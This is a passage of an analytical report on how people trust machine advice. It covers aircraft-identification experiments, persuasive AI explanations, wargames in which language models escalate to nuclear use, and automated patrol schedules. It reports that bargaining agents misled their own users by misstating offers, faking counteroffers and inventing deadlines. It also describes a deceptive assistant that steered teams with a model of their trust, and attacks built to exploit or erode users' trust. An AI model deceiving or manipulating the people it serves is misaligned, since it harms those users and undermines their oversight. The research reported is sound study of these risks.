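Delegating can also leave someone worse off when the agent bargains as well as they do. Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, had 2,234 people bargain in groups of three over how to divide 12 points. All the players were human, but some were labelled as AI. In groups with both kinds of label, the players labelled as AI earned about 18 per cent less, and the gap was much the same when the instructions described them as acting for a person. Someone who bargains with people through an AI agent may therefore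 do better if those people don't know they are dealing with one, but this disadvantage should matter less where both sides use machines.

An owner can also stay involved while her agent negotiates, which Anthropic did not allow. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with eight models in seven bargaining games. One side's agent could consult a simulated user, who also had to approve the final deal. That side's payout rose by 13.7 per cent on average. The gain disappeared when the user sent only neutral messages such as "I'll leave it to you", so having a user approve the deal did not help by itself.

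The simulated user was a capable model, GPT-5.6 Terra, and some of the gain may have come from its advice. A busy person might add less. Users in this experiment could not see the agents' messages to each other, so a person in the same position would also depend on the agent for news of the talks. In 14.3 per cent of games, agents misled their own users, for example by misstating the other side's offer, falsely claiming to have sent a counteroffer, or inventing a deadline.

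## Experiments on how people use and misuse machine advice

An agent that misreports an offer harms its owner only if she believes it. Experimenters test how readily people believe machines by giving people machine advice that is sometimes wrong and recording when they follow it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used a military task to test 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy.

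### Friend or enemy

Each participant had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. A guide showed three features to look for: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. Participants first did five practice rounds without a time limit and learned after each one whether they had been right. Ten test rounds followed, with these steps:

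1. The participant had 10 or 7 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft and call it friendly or enemy.
2. A teammate offered its own identification. The instructions described this teammate as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still undergoing testing and training.
3. The participant saw her first answer again and either kept it or changed it.

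In about one round in nine, participants received no advice and their first answer stood. The experimenters decided at random whether each piece of advice was correct, so it was wrong about half the time, regardless of how well tested the teammate was supposed to be. Participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice against the guide in the first five rounds, but not in the last five, when one of the three features was completely hidden.

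Kahn and colleagues count it as automation bias when a cadet correctly identifies an aircraft as an enemy, then changes her answer after reading that a well-tested algorithm has identified it as friendly. They count it as algorithm aversion when she wrongly answers "friendly" and keeps that answer after the algorithm has correctly identified an enemy.

Horowitz and Kahn mainly measured how often people changed their answers. When the advice came from an AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI did so about 20 per cent of the time. The rate was 25 per cent among people with a moderate amount and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn had predicted a pattern like this, because beginners often overestimate how much they understand. People also relied more on the AI if they had done badly in the practice rounds. Those who got every round wrong changed their answers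 more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score.

Half the advice was right, so changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. The low rate among the best-informed people could simply mean that they were hard to influence. But Horowitz and Kahn also found some evidence that knowledge improved people's choices. They looked at participants who had got fewer than three of the five practice rounds right, and compared changes that corrected a mistake with changes that introduced one. Corrections made up about half of these changes among people who knew little about AI and nearly 70 per cent among those who knew the most.

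### Cadets and comparable civilians

For their comparison group, Kahn and colleagues took the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked only at the AI's advice in the five easier rounds.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch to the AI's correct answer | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
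| Adjusted rate of following wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

By this count, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians did, but both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds.

The adjusted rates in the bottom row are about twice as high as the raw ones because they use only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, while the raw rates also include rounds in which it was right. If the AI was wrong in half the rounds, the rates would be 20 errors out of 258 (7.8 per cent) and 143 out of 796 (18.0 per cent), close to the adjusted figures. The adjustment also allows for differences in age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it. The bottom row is the one to use for deciding how far to trust a supervisor, because it estimates how often she will accept a bad recommendation when she gets one.

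The same arithmetic casts doubt on the figure of 45 per cent. If the AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' rounds, 229 rejections would mean that they turned down almost nine out of ten correct recommendations. More likely, the count includes cadets who had been right from the start and had no reason to switch. Cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right. If they did as well in the test, they would have received correct advice after a wrong first answer in only about 60 rounds. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not reduce their reluctance to follow good advice, but these numbers cannot support that conclusion. They acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

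The evidence for the difference in automation bias is stronger, though its cause is unclear. Skill could explain part of it. The civilians got only 52 per cent of the practice rounds right, close to chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser. But the gap remains after the adjustment for practice scores. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training, including training with AI, made the cadets more careful. The cadets knew more about AI and were more likely to doubt that it is more accurate than people. Yet neither knowledge of AI nor attitudes towards it predicted who would follow wrong advice, which gives little support to the idea that teaching people about AI caused the difference.

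The groups differed in other ways too. The cadets were volunteers from one American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology, but experience with chatbots could affect how much people trust an AI's answer.

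The experiment also leaves out the errors people make when a machine raises no alarm, which are the errors an enemy hiding from a sensor relies on. Kahn and colleagues could not measure these omissions because participants could not revise their answers in rounds without advice.

The AI's errors were also random, and an enemy who chose them would probably fool participants more often. Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answers about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, where one feature was hidden. The cadets' rate of 8.3 per cent comes from rounds in which they could have caught every error by looking at the guide.

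### Military personnel who preferred a human source

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel made targeting decisions with a close copy of a real decision support system. Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the software than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information, and the researchers found no sign of automation bias. Schneier (2026) reprinted the abstract in *AI for Military Support*, and Shereshevsky (2026) describes the work, which he did with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*.

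Preferring human sources is a mistake only if the software is more reliable than the officers, and comparing approval rates does not show whether it is. Shereshevsky also warns against relying too heavily on a single study. Still, the result is evidence against the assumption, common among legal scholars, that soldiers will approve whatever a computer recommends.

American officers also had conditions for trusting a machine. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer read nine descriptions of a large war against an enemy of similar strength, in which the Army had adopted a new AI technology. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including the system's precision, how much control people kept, who regulated the system and how many civilians died. The officers rated their trust,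 and Lushenko converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

Officers' trust averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Officers also trusted internationally regulated systems more. Civilian deaths had the largest effect. The highest toll lowered trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest.

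Whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology made no detectable difference on average, though one officer remarked that if China had it, China might also have found ways to counter it. The lack of a difference is a little surprising, since an opponent who has a copy of a system can practise against it, as Wang and colleagues did with KataGo.

The officers performed no task, so their answers may not match what they would do with a recommendation in front of them. They also knew how each war had turned out, whereas an officer approving a strike has to decide how much to trust the recommendation before she knows the death toll.

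### Why a more accurate aid can be easier to exploit

People tend to check a machine less when it is usually right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Checking less is partly reasonable, because if an aid errs once in a thousand cases, someone who checks every case will spend almost all her effort confirming correct answers.

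An opponent makes the habit more costly. Here are two invented aids, the second more accurate and therefore less closely watched:

| | Aid A | Aid B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error rate | 10% | 1% |
| Share of errors the user catches | 80% | 10% |
| Ordinary errors that get through | 2% | 0.9% |
| Forced errors that get through | 20% | 90% |

Aid B is better than A against random faults, even though its user hardly checks it, but much worse against an opponent who can make either aid err whenever he likes. B's accuracy may make it harder to fool, and it would be the safer choice if the opponent could force an error in B less than two-ninths as often as in A. But the success of the Go attacks suggests that a low error rate in ordinary use is not good evidence that an aid is hard to fool.

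A supervisor's record can mislead in the same way. The user of aid B sees only nine bad decisions per thousand and may conclude that she is checking it well enough. But the number is low almost entirely because the aid rarely errs, which also gives her little practice at catching errors.

### Whether a person improves on the machine

Many organisations keep a person in the process because they assume that two judges are better than one. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) tested this by combining the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured how well people, the AI, and the two together performed. To compare different tasks, the paper expressed differences in performance in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results are spread.

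On average, people working with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. This loss was slightly larger, at 0.27, in tasks that required a choice from a fixed set of options, as most of the decisions in this report do.

When people outperformed the AI, the two together did better than either alone, beating the people by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person lowered its performance by 0.54 standard deviations. One research team found both patterns using the same interface and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time in each task. People identified birds with 81 per cent accuracy alone and 90 per cent with the AI. They spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy alone and 69 per cent with the AI, still below the AI's own 73 per cent.

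Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust a machine. In more than 95 per cent of the cases they analysed, the person made the final decision, so someone with poor judgement could overrule a more accurate machine. The results varied so widely between experiments that the averages are at best a rough guide to any particular task.

An attack can change whether an AI does better alone or with a person. On ordinary hotel reviews, adding the person lowers accuracy by four percentage points. Suppose someone learns to write fake reviews that always fool the AI, and that a person working with it still recognises 30 per cent of them. The pair would do better than the AI alone once these fakes made up more than about 12 per cent of all reviews. If the person recognised only 10 per cent of them, the threshold would be about 29 per cent. So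 it may be worth keeping someone who slightly lowers accuracy on ordinary reviews, but only if she can catch a fair share of the errors an opponent would cause.

### Attacks on people's trust

Researchers have seldom studied how an opponent could exploit automation bias or algorithm aversion in real users. Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025), in *Position*, searched a list of 9,275 papers on fooling AI systems and found only nine that dealt in any depth with the people who use those systems. They narrowed the list with keywords and an automatic comparison of abstracts before reading, so they may have missed some relevant papers, but the proportion is clearly small.

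In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) tested whether persuasive explanations could lead people to trust wrong answers. They showed each of 205 people 40 exam-style questions on subjects such as medicine, business and law. Each question came with an AI's answer and a short explanation written by a language model. The answer was correct in 10 cases and wrong in 30, and the explanation supported it either way. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 and gave their main reason.

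The explanation was the main reason for about 65 per cent of the ratings. These ratings averaged 4.53 for wrong answers and 4.59 for correct ones, a difference that could easily arise by chance. People who relied on their own knowledge were much better at telling wrong answers from correct ones, with average ratings of 4.47 and 5.76. But they gave only 20 per cent of the ratings of wrong answers and 25 per cent of the ratings of correct ones.

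The near-tie slightly overstates how gullible people were. Someone who recognised a wrong answer would probably give her own knowledge as the reason, which would exclude her from the first comparison. With the two groups combined, correct answers scored about 0.4 points higher on the seven-point scale. That advantage is still small, and it means most people could not reliably tell a sound argument from a false one. They trusted wrong answers to easy questions least, rating them about a point lower than wrong answers to hard ones.

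Correct and wrong answers came with the same kinds of explanation, so the comparison does not show how much the explanations increased trust. Participants also rated their trust without having to answer the questions themselves, so the experiment does not show how many would have acted on a wrong answer. Fan and colleagues did find that trust fell gradually when people repeatedly spotted wrong answers, and recovered after a run of correct ones. An attacker who wants people to keep following wrong advice therefore has to worry about detection. In their 2025 simulations, Fan and colleagues also found that more frequent attacks were not always more effective, because an AI can't mislead people who have stopped relying on it.

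An attacker might want people to lose trust in an AI. *Strategic Adversarial Attacks in AI-assisted Decision Making to Reduce Human Trust* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 225 people identified birds with the help of an AI that was normally 96 per cent accurate. The researchers altered five of the first 16 pictures so that the AI would name the wrong species. They chose the five at random for some participants, and for others they chose pictures on which people tend to be confident. The AI was then right about all of the next ten pictures, so ignoring it could only make participants less accurate.

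People agreed with the AI less often on those ten if its earlier errors had been on pictures they felt sure about. The effect was small, explaining about 2 per cent of the variation between people, although a difference this large would arise by chance only about 3 per cent of the time. Stated trust also fell more, though that result was weaker, and there was no significant difference in how often people switched to the AI's answer after first disagreeing with it. Every participant saw five errors, so the experiment cannot measure how much the attack reduced trust overall.

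The attacker in Lu and colleagues' experiment had full knowledge of the AI. The researchers could also predict where participants would feel confident, because 179 other people had already labelled birds for them. An enemy would rarely know as much about a particular command post, but he might not need to if he can guess which mistakes would look most foolish to the people inside. An opponent who can't match the other side's system may therefore still be able to make its users ignore it.

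A hostile machine can also adapt its advice to the people it is deceiving. In *Learning to Lie*, teams of three people answered trivia questions with an AI assistant, not knowing that it was working against them. The assistant used a model of how their trust changed to steer the group's decisions. The experiment tested two such models, one inspired by earlier research and one learned from data, and both harmed the teams' results even though members could compare notes.

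### Remedies

A simple precaution is to have people make their own judgment before they see the machine's. Both aircraft experiments and the bird experiment required this of everyone, so they cannot show how much it helps. Even with this precaution, the cadets accepted about one wrong recommendation in twelve. It also produces a record that lets a supervisor see how often someone gave up a right answer after reading the advice. There is no such record when the sergeant only signs the computer's rosters. But people who have committed to an answer may be slower to accept a correction, much as patrol officers may stick to their habits and override a sound schedule.

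Independent checking has better support. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti as finding that the most effective designs against automation bias get people to think critically about a machine's output and verify it themselves. The 2026 experiment by Fan and colleagues fits this, since people who could draw on their own knowledge were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Against an opponent, the check also has to use information that the opponent can't alter. If the sergeant suspects a false alarm, she would do better to telephone someone at the terminal than to look at the software's own log, which the intruder may be able to edit.

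Explanations are a less dependable remedy. Detailed information made Israeli personnel more willing to accept the software's recommendations, but Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor showing the AI's confidence significantly affected how well people and machines performed together. According to Kahn and colleagues, simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. Greater acceptance helps only when the advice is good, and an opponent who has taken over the system can also write its explanations.

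Another option is to give people and machines separate parts of the job, so that neither has to second-guess the other. Only three of the 106 experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues examined fixed such a division in advance. The pairs in those three outperformed the better partner working alone by 0.22 standard deviations, but with so few results the true effect could be zero or negative. A guard who decides how much each target is worth and leaves the random draw to software already divides the work this way.

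Training is the remedy that military institutions most often propose. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) draw on case studies of Tesla's Autopilot, airliners and air defence to recommend training alongside better design and procedures. The West Point result is encouraging, but people were not randomly assigned to become cadets. A better test would train a randomly chosen half of a group, then expose everyone to errors that an opponent had chosen. It should also measure how much good advice participants rejected, because teaching people to distrust every recommendation would also reduce automation bias.

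The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told their teammate had been tested extensively as when told its testing was unfinished. Whether the teammate was an AI or a human made little difference. Comparable civilians responded almost the same way to both descriptions. The cadets' reaction would be sensible if the descriptions were accurate, but in the experiment the advice was right half the time under both.

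An accurate description of a system can still mislead its supervisor in a contest against an adversary if it comes from ordinary tests. KataGo's match results, for example, would have been misleading in this way. A supervisor needs to know how the system did against people trying to fool it, and how recently they tried.

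## Wargames and military exercises

In most experiments on trust, one person judges one recommendation at a time. Government officials also have to decide how much authority their machines will have in a crisis, and they usually decide as a group, facing an enemy who will respond. No two countries have fought a nuclear war with each other, so researchers use wargames to study such decisions about nuclear weapons.

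Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, describe wargames as a way to study human judgment under uncertainty and competitive pressure. They are as interested in how and why players reach a decision as in what they decide. A wargame cannot show how often people would make the same decision in real life. The designers pick the crisis and the players risk nothing, so if a fifth of teams launch a nuclear attack, that does not mean a fifth of real crises would end in nuclear attack. But if researchers run the same game many times and vary one feature at random, they can learn how that feature affects people's choices.

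### A weakness in the nuclear command network

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on the International Crisis Wargame, which 580 players played in 115 groups. The players included students, naval officers, diplomats, technologists and nuclear specialists, and 71 per cent were American. Each group of four to six played the cabinet of a fictional nuclear power. In the first scenario, an equally strong neighbour has stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the region. In the second, which 97 of the groups also played, the neighbour invades and considers using nuclear weapons first. Groups wrote a plan for each scenario, choosing from 16 actions and explaining their strategy in their own words.

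Schneider and colleagues randomly assigned whether each group had a cyber weapon against the neighbour's nuclear command network, and whether the neighbour had one against the group's network. These networks carry warnings to leaders and launch orders to the forces. Each group learned both conditions before planning. Either weapon would probably work, and would stop the victim from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Groups with a vulnerable network were told that it was unclear how to fix the vulnerability. Vulnerable groups without a cyber weapon are the closest match to a side facing better technology, although the two states were otherwise equal.

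| What the group had | Nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Nuclear weapons used, second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber weapon only | 41% | 21% |
| Cyber weapon and vulnerability | 38% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No group used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. Eight or nine did in the second, and all of them had the cyber weapon. About half of all groups had it, so if the weapon made no difference, the chance that all the groups that used nuclear weapons would have it is less than 1 in 200. The gap between 21 and 11 per cent is much weaker evidence, because it is a difference of two or three groups.

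Schneider and colleagues attribute the danger to overconfidence. In the second scenario, 82 per cent of groups that had the cyber weapon but not the vulnerability used the weapon, as did 92 per cent of groups that had both. Forty-three groups described plans to disable or destroy the neighbour's nuclear forces, and all but four of these plans relied on a cyberattack. More than 30 per cent of groups without a cyber weapon wrote one into their plans. Players had read almost identical descriptions of the weapon and the vulnerability, but they tended to count on the weapon and play down the vulnerability.

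No group said it used nuclear weapons because it might soon lose the ability to launch them. Many scholars had expected vulnerability to be the greater danger because it gives a government this reason to launch early. Among players whose groups had only the vulnerability, 60 per cent said after the first scenario that it had made them more restrained with nuclear weapons, and 48 per cent said so after the second. Some doubted that their weapons would work. The evidence that vulnerability caused restraint rests largely on these answers, because groups with neither a weapon nor a vulnerability did not use nuclear weapons either.

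### Why vulnerable groups turned to automation

Many vulnerable groups wanted to be able to retaliate even if the neighbour cut their network. Some chose predelegation, giving subordinates or machines authority in advance to act without further orders. Others planned to automate launch. One group wrote that it would "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces". Another would let lower-level commanders retaliate for a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command network, and would tell the neighbour so. A third would announce that every nuclear site could launch on its own authority if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war.

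Schneider and colleagues say that "many" teams made such plans but give no count. The game therefore shows that people under this kind of pressure think of the idea, but not how much more common the vulnerability made it.

The groups that announced their plans hoped to deter the neighbour, as in the theory of automated retaliation, but they risked a mistaken launch. Suppose the neighbour has a 3 per cent chance of attacking if it thinks it can block retaliation, and a 1 per cent chance if it knows that local commanders already have authority to launch. This predelegation then makes nuclear war less likely only if it adds less than two percentage points to the risk of an accidental or unauthorised launch. A cabinet in a crisis would have little basis for estimating these numbers. The group that promised to retaliate for an attack on its network took an extra risk, because a commander who loses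 contact may not be able to tell an attack from a breakdown.

Each group wrote only one plan per scenario, and no opponent responded to it, so nobody had to deal with a false alarm after predelegating, or with a neighbour who did not believe the announcement. Schneider and colleagues also made the cyber weapon unrealistically powerful to see whether even an extreme case would change behaviour. They say such a weapon is unlikely to exist unless a state has built a highly centralised command network with very few backups.

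*Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) examines that condition more closely, using network theory instead of new games. A network that runs through a few large hubs is efficient and easy to control, but losing one hub can disable much of it. An attacker confident of causing that much damage has the strongest reason to strike first. A network with many small hubs and several routes between them is harder to disable. But its complexity makes accidents more likely if nuclear and conventional forces share it, since an attack on one may also disrupt the other.

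Schneider is most worried about attacks that falsify data. These are more likely to succeed than attacks that shut down a command centre, and a few false entries could lead operators to distrust everything they receive. If fear of cyberattack had already led a government to put its forces on alert and delegate control of them in advance, even minor interference could cause an accidental launch. An automatic launch system would be a particularly poor defence because it would act on the false data. But Schneider notes that wargames and past false alarms suggest that people tend to treat signs of a nuclear attack very cautiously, as Petrov did in 1983.

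The players could not rebuild their network during a crisis, which may have made automation look better than it would to a government with years to prepare. Such a government could add duplicate command posts and communication links, which Schneider considers the safest but most expensive option. Strengthening the defences of existing hubs would cost less, but the network would then depend entirely on keeping attackers out.

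### Language models as players

Researchers can have language models replay a crisis thousands of times, at far lower cost than gathering experts. The same models may advise leaders in a real crisis. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared three OpenAI models with 214 national security experts, who played in 48 teams. The game simulated a confrontation between American and Chinese vessels near Taiwan. Teams first recommended rules for using a new AI weapon. The weapon then misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the teams had to plan a response.

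GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched them on ten and GPT-4o on nine, so the more capable models were not more like the experts. In the first move, all three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon. But after making de-escalating choices in the first move, GPT-4 took aggressive action in the second 73 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 86 per cent, compared with about 65 per cent for the expert teams.

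The models were also poor at representing different kinds of people. Lamparth and colleagues told them that every player on a team was a strict pacifist, or that every player was an aggressive sociopath, and found no significant difference in the teams' actions. The simulated players rarely disagreed with one another. A planner who used such a model to simulate a particular enemy leader would learn little about that leader.

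Lamparth and colleagues told teams of experts, at random, that the AI weapon was more or less accurate and that its crew was well or poorly trained. Neither had a detectable effect on the experts' choices. With only 48 teams, the game could have missed a moderate effect, but the result is still troubling because accuracy and training should matter a lot to anyone deciding how freely a weapon may fire. The cadets in the aircraft experiment did respond to how well tested their adviser was said to be.

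Newer models did not match people closely either. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, gave six models the same briefings and options as students who had taken part in four crisis simulations at American universities. The models picked the same option as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Each decision had three to six options, so random guesses would match the students 17 to 33 per cent of the time, and the models did no better than that in the second round. Part of the drop may be because the simulation with the highest agreement, of a wildfire, had only one round.

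Most wargames have no correct answer, so differing from students is not necessarily a fault. The game Colonel Blotto does have a score. Each player divides a fixed force among several battlefields, and the larger force on each battlefield wins it. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) ran tournaments of this game, the first of which had more than 200 human players, and found that people did better than language models. The human players seemed to base their strategies on the rules and did not change them much when their opponents were models.

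### What a leader who asked a model would hear

A leader who asks an AI model the same question twice might get different advice. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put questions based on 151 nuclear-policy scenarios to eight American and Chinese models five times each, shuffling the answer options each time. In questions about escalating a crisis, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43 per cent of these questions. On about a third of them, no answer came up more than three times.

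The models' advice also depended on which state they were advising and how the question was worded. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models recommended nuclear options more often when Jensen and colleagues added that the state's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which Jensen and colleagues cite, found that some models recommended a strike far less often when asked to reason in Japanese instead of English.

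An opponent could exploit a model's sensitivity to deadlines. In Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), three models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one. GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and 75 per cent with one, and became much more willing to escalate when time was running out. The number of games is small, but a government that knew its rival relied on such a model could use the model's response to deadlines to decide whether to issue an ultimatum. It could learn that response by buying access to the same model and simulating the crisis many times. Variation in the model's answers would give little protection, because the government could estimate how often each answer comes up.

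None of Payne's models conceded or withdrew, although some reduced the level of violence. According to Panda and Reddie, the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. In the second scenario of the International Crisis Wargame, 9 per cent of the human groups used nuclear weapons. The two figures are not comparable because Payne's games lasted many turns and either of the two active sides could escalate, while each human group made a single plan.

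Panda and Reddie suggest that models escalate because of the text they were trained on. Strategists have written far more about threats and resolve than about accepting defeat, and governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons to deter enemies, while officials' doubts tend to stay private. Panda and Reddie also find it reasonable to suspect that training on human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers shape its later ones, contributes to escalation. However, *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) recounts an earlier wargame in which the only model without such training escalated the most.

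Cautious advice can also be dangerous. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a December 2023 game in which a human team and GPT-4 separately managed the American side of a crisis over Taiwan. The human team threatened force and escorted ships through a Chinese blockade, while GPT-4 mostly tried to calm the crisis. The staff members playing China attacked two Taiwanese-held islands when they faced GPT-4, but backed down against the human team. This was a single game, and the China players, who were American, heard some of the human team's discussions. Still, it illustrates a risk that tests of a model's answers alone would miss, because the harm came from the opponent's response to the model's caution.

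GPT-4's one clear use to the human team was proposing measures they had not considered, such as evacuation plans and a public information campaign. The team said afterwards that they would probably have adopted many of these measures. A model can help by adding options even if it chooses among them unreliably. Leaders who also want its recommendation could have their staff ask repeatedly, reordering the options and removing any pressure from the wording, and treat a changing answer as a warning that the recommendation may be unreliable.

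Leaders may also face these models as opponents in training. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a game in which 15 NATO defence attachés and other senior military representatives faced a Russia run by ChatGPT in an Arctic crisis. The model combined military moves, export bans and staged media footage well enough to split the allies over how to respond. But it never made a nuclear threat, and it tended to increase pressure in small steps whatever NATO did. Its instructions penalised escalation, which probably explains some of this restraint. Experts on Russia considered it more measured than the real Kremlin, so officers who trained only against it might be unprepared for a sudden, disproportionate response.

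### The Air Force's planning tools

The US Air Force has compared people and machines on a narrower task, producing battle plans, in exercises called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the second exercise, held in August 2025, machines produced recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times as many options as teams working without them, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*.

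Fast recommendations were not always valid. The U.S. Department of War reported that a single change to one algorithm would have raised its share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to more than 90 per cent. One flaw therefore caused at least two-thirds of that algorithm's invalid recommendations, and an enemy who found it before the developers did could try to trigger it.

In the third exercise, in September 2025, tools from six companies competed against American, Canadian and British personnel. The problems included planning an airstrike, rerouting aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a disabled ship. People took about 19 minutes to plan, and the tools were up to 90 per cent faster. Evaluators judged 48 per cent of the human plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 97 per cent for the best tool, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human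 planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026).

These figures compare the best of six tools with the people as a group, which favours the machines. The company behind that tool had reformatted all the briefing data so its software could read them. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told Breaking Defense that the exercise deliberately put people under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. One participant had only two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. Ohlund said none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating plans is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

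The 97 per cent figure also applies to plans the tool wrote, not to the decisions of officers choosing among them. Vaccaro and colleagues' review suggests that officers using the tool might do worse than the tool alone on problems like these, where the tool performs better than they do. The officers might still be useful if an enemy had interfered with the tool.

People and tools in the exercise worked from the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included spreadsheets listing how likely each missile or jammer was to defeat a given target. People forgot or misremembered some of this under pressure, whereas "the computer does not forget", as Ohlund put it. This helps only if the figures are right. Breaking Defense's account doesn't mention any attempt by the simulated enemy to alter them. If the enemy had changed one, the tool could have carried the error into every plan that depended on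 it, while an officer who knew the missile from experience might have noticed. A later exercise could test this by letting the enemy team change a few entries and counting how many bad plans the officers approve.

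## Field evidence from automated patrol schedules

Police and coast guards have used automated patrol schedules in places where a real attacker could be watching. Researchers at the University of Southern California developed two of the best documented programs, ARMOR for Los Angeles International Airport and PROTECT for the US Coast Guard, which first used it in the Port of Boston. The researchers wanted schedules that an attacker could study for months without gaining much.

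The schedules people made had patterns in both places. Pita, Jain and colleagues report in *Deployed ARMOR Protection* that the airport police alternated their road checkpoints before ARMOR. A driver who passed a checkpoint on Monday could expect that road to be clear on Tuesday. In Boston, Coast Guard patrols peaked on one day of the week and were scarce on another.

### How ARMOR draws up a schedule

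ARMOR began scheduling checkpoints in August 2007 and dog teams that November. The police enter how many checkpoints they can staff, how long each time slot lasts and how many days to plan. The program also needs estimates of the damage an attacker using each road could do, as well as traffic volumes, because heavy traffic makes it harder to catch someone at a checkpoint. The police don't know who might attack, so ARMOR models several types of attacker, from amateurs to well-financed terrorists, and gives each a probability. It treats the contest as a game that, like most security contests, is not zero-sum.

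For each time slot, ARMOR calculates the mixed strategy with the best expected result for the police. It assumes that every type of attacker knows the probabilities and either picks the road that is best for him or stays away. The largest of these games had 784 possible assignments of dog teams, and ARMOR could solve it for four types of attacker within 80 seconds.

Pita and colleagues illustrate the next step with three roads, A, B and C, and two checkpoints. A and B lead to valuable targets and C does not. ARMOR might assign a probability of 70 per cent to the pair A and B, 15 per cent to A and C, and 15 per cent to B and C. It then draws one pair according to these probabilities and shows it to the police. Over time, A and B each have a checkpoint 85 per cent of the time and C has one 30 per cent of the time.

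Officers can force a checkpoint, forbid one, or require at least one within a set of time slots. They may need to do this when they have intelligence about a particular road that the program lacks. The first schedules for dog teams prescribed the patrols in great detail, and officers preferred a looser version that let them respond to events.

### Overrides that make a schedule predictable

If an officer forbids a checkpoint on road C, ARMOR has to choose A and B. An attacker can learn little from this if it happens once, but if it happens every week, anyone who watches can learn that C is open. ARMOR therefore warns officers when they force a combination that it would rarely choose or forbid one that it would choose often, but officers can ignore the warning.

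Overrides that favour the more valuable target leave the other less protected. In the example of the guard with two targets, if overrides raise her coverage of the first target from two-thirds to 80 per cent, an attacker who notices can raise her average loss from 0.67 to 0.80 by attacking the second.

The warnings that Pita and colleagues describe might not catch this. Forcing the first target would not look unusual because it is already the more likely choice, and the second is not likely enough for forbidding it to stand out. Pita and colleagues leave subtler effects of overrides to future work. A better warning would show the new worst-case loss, based on how often each target is covered after the overrides.

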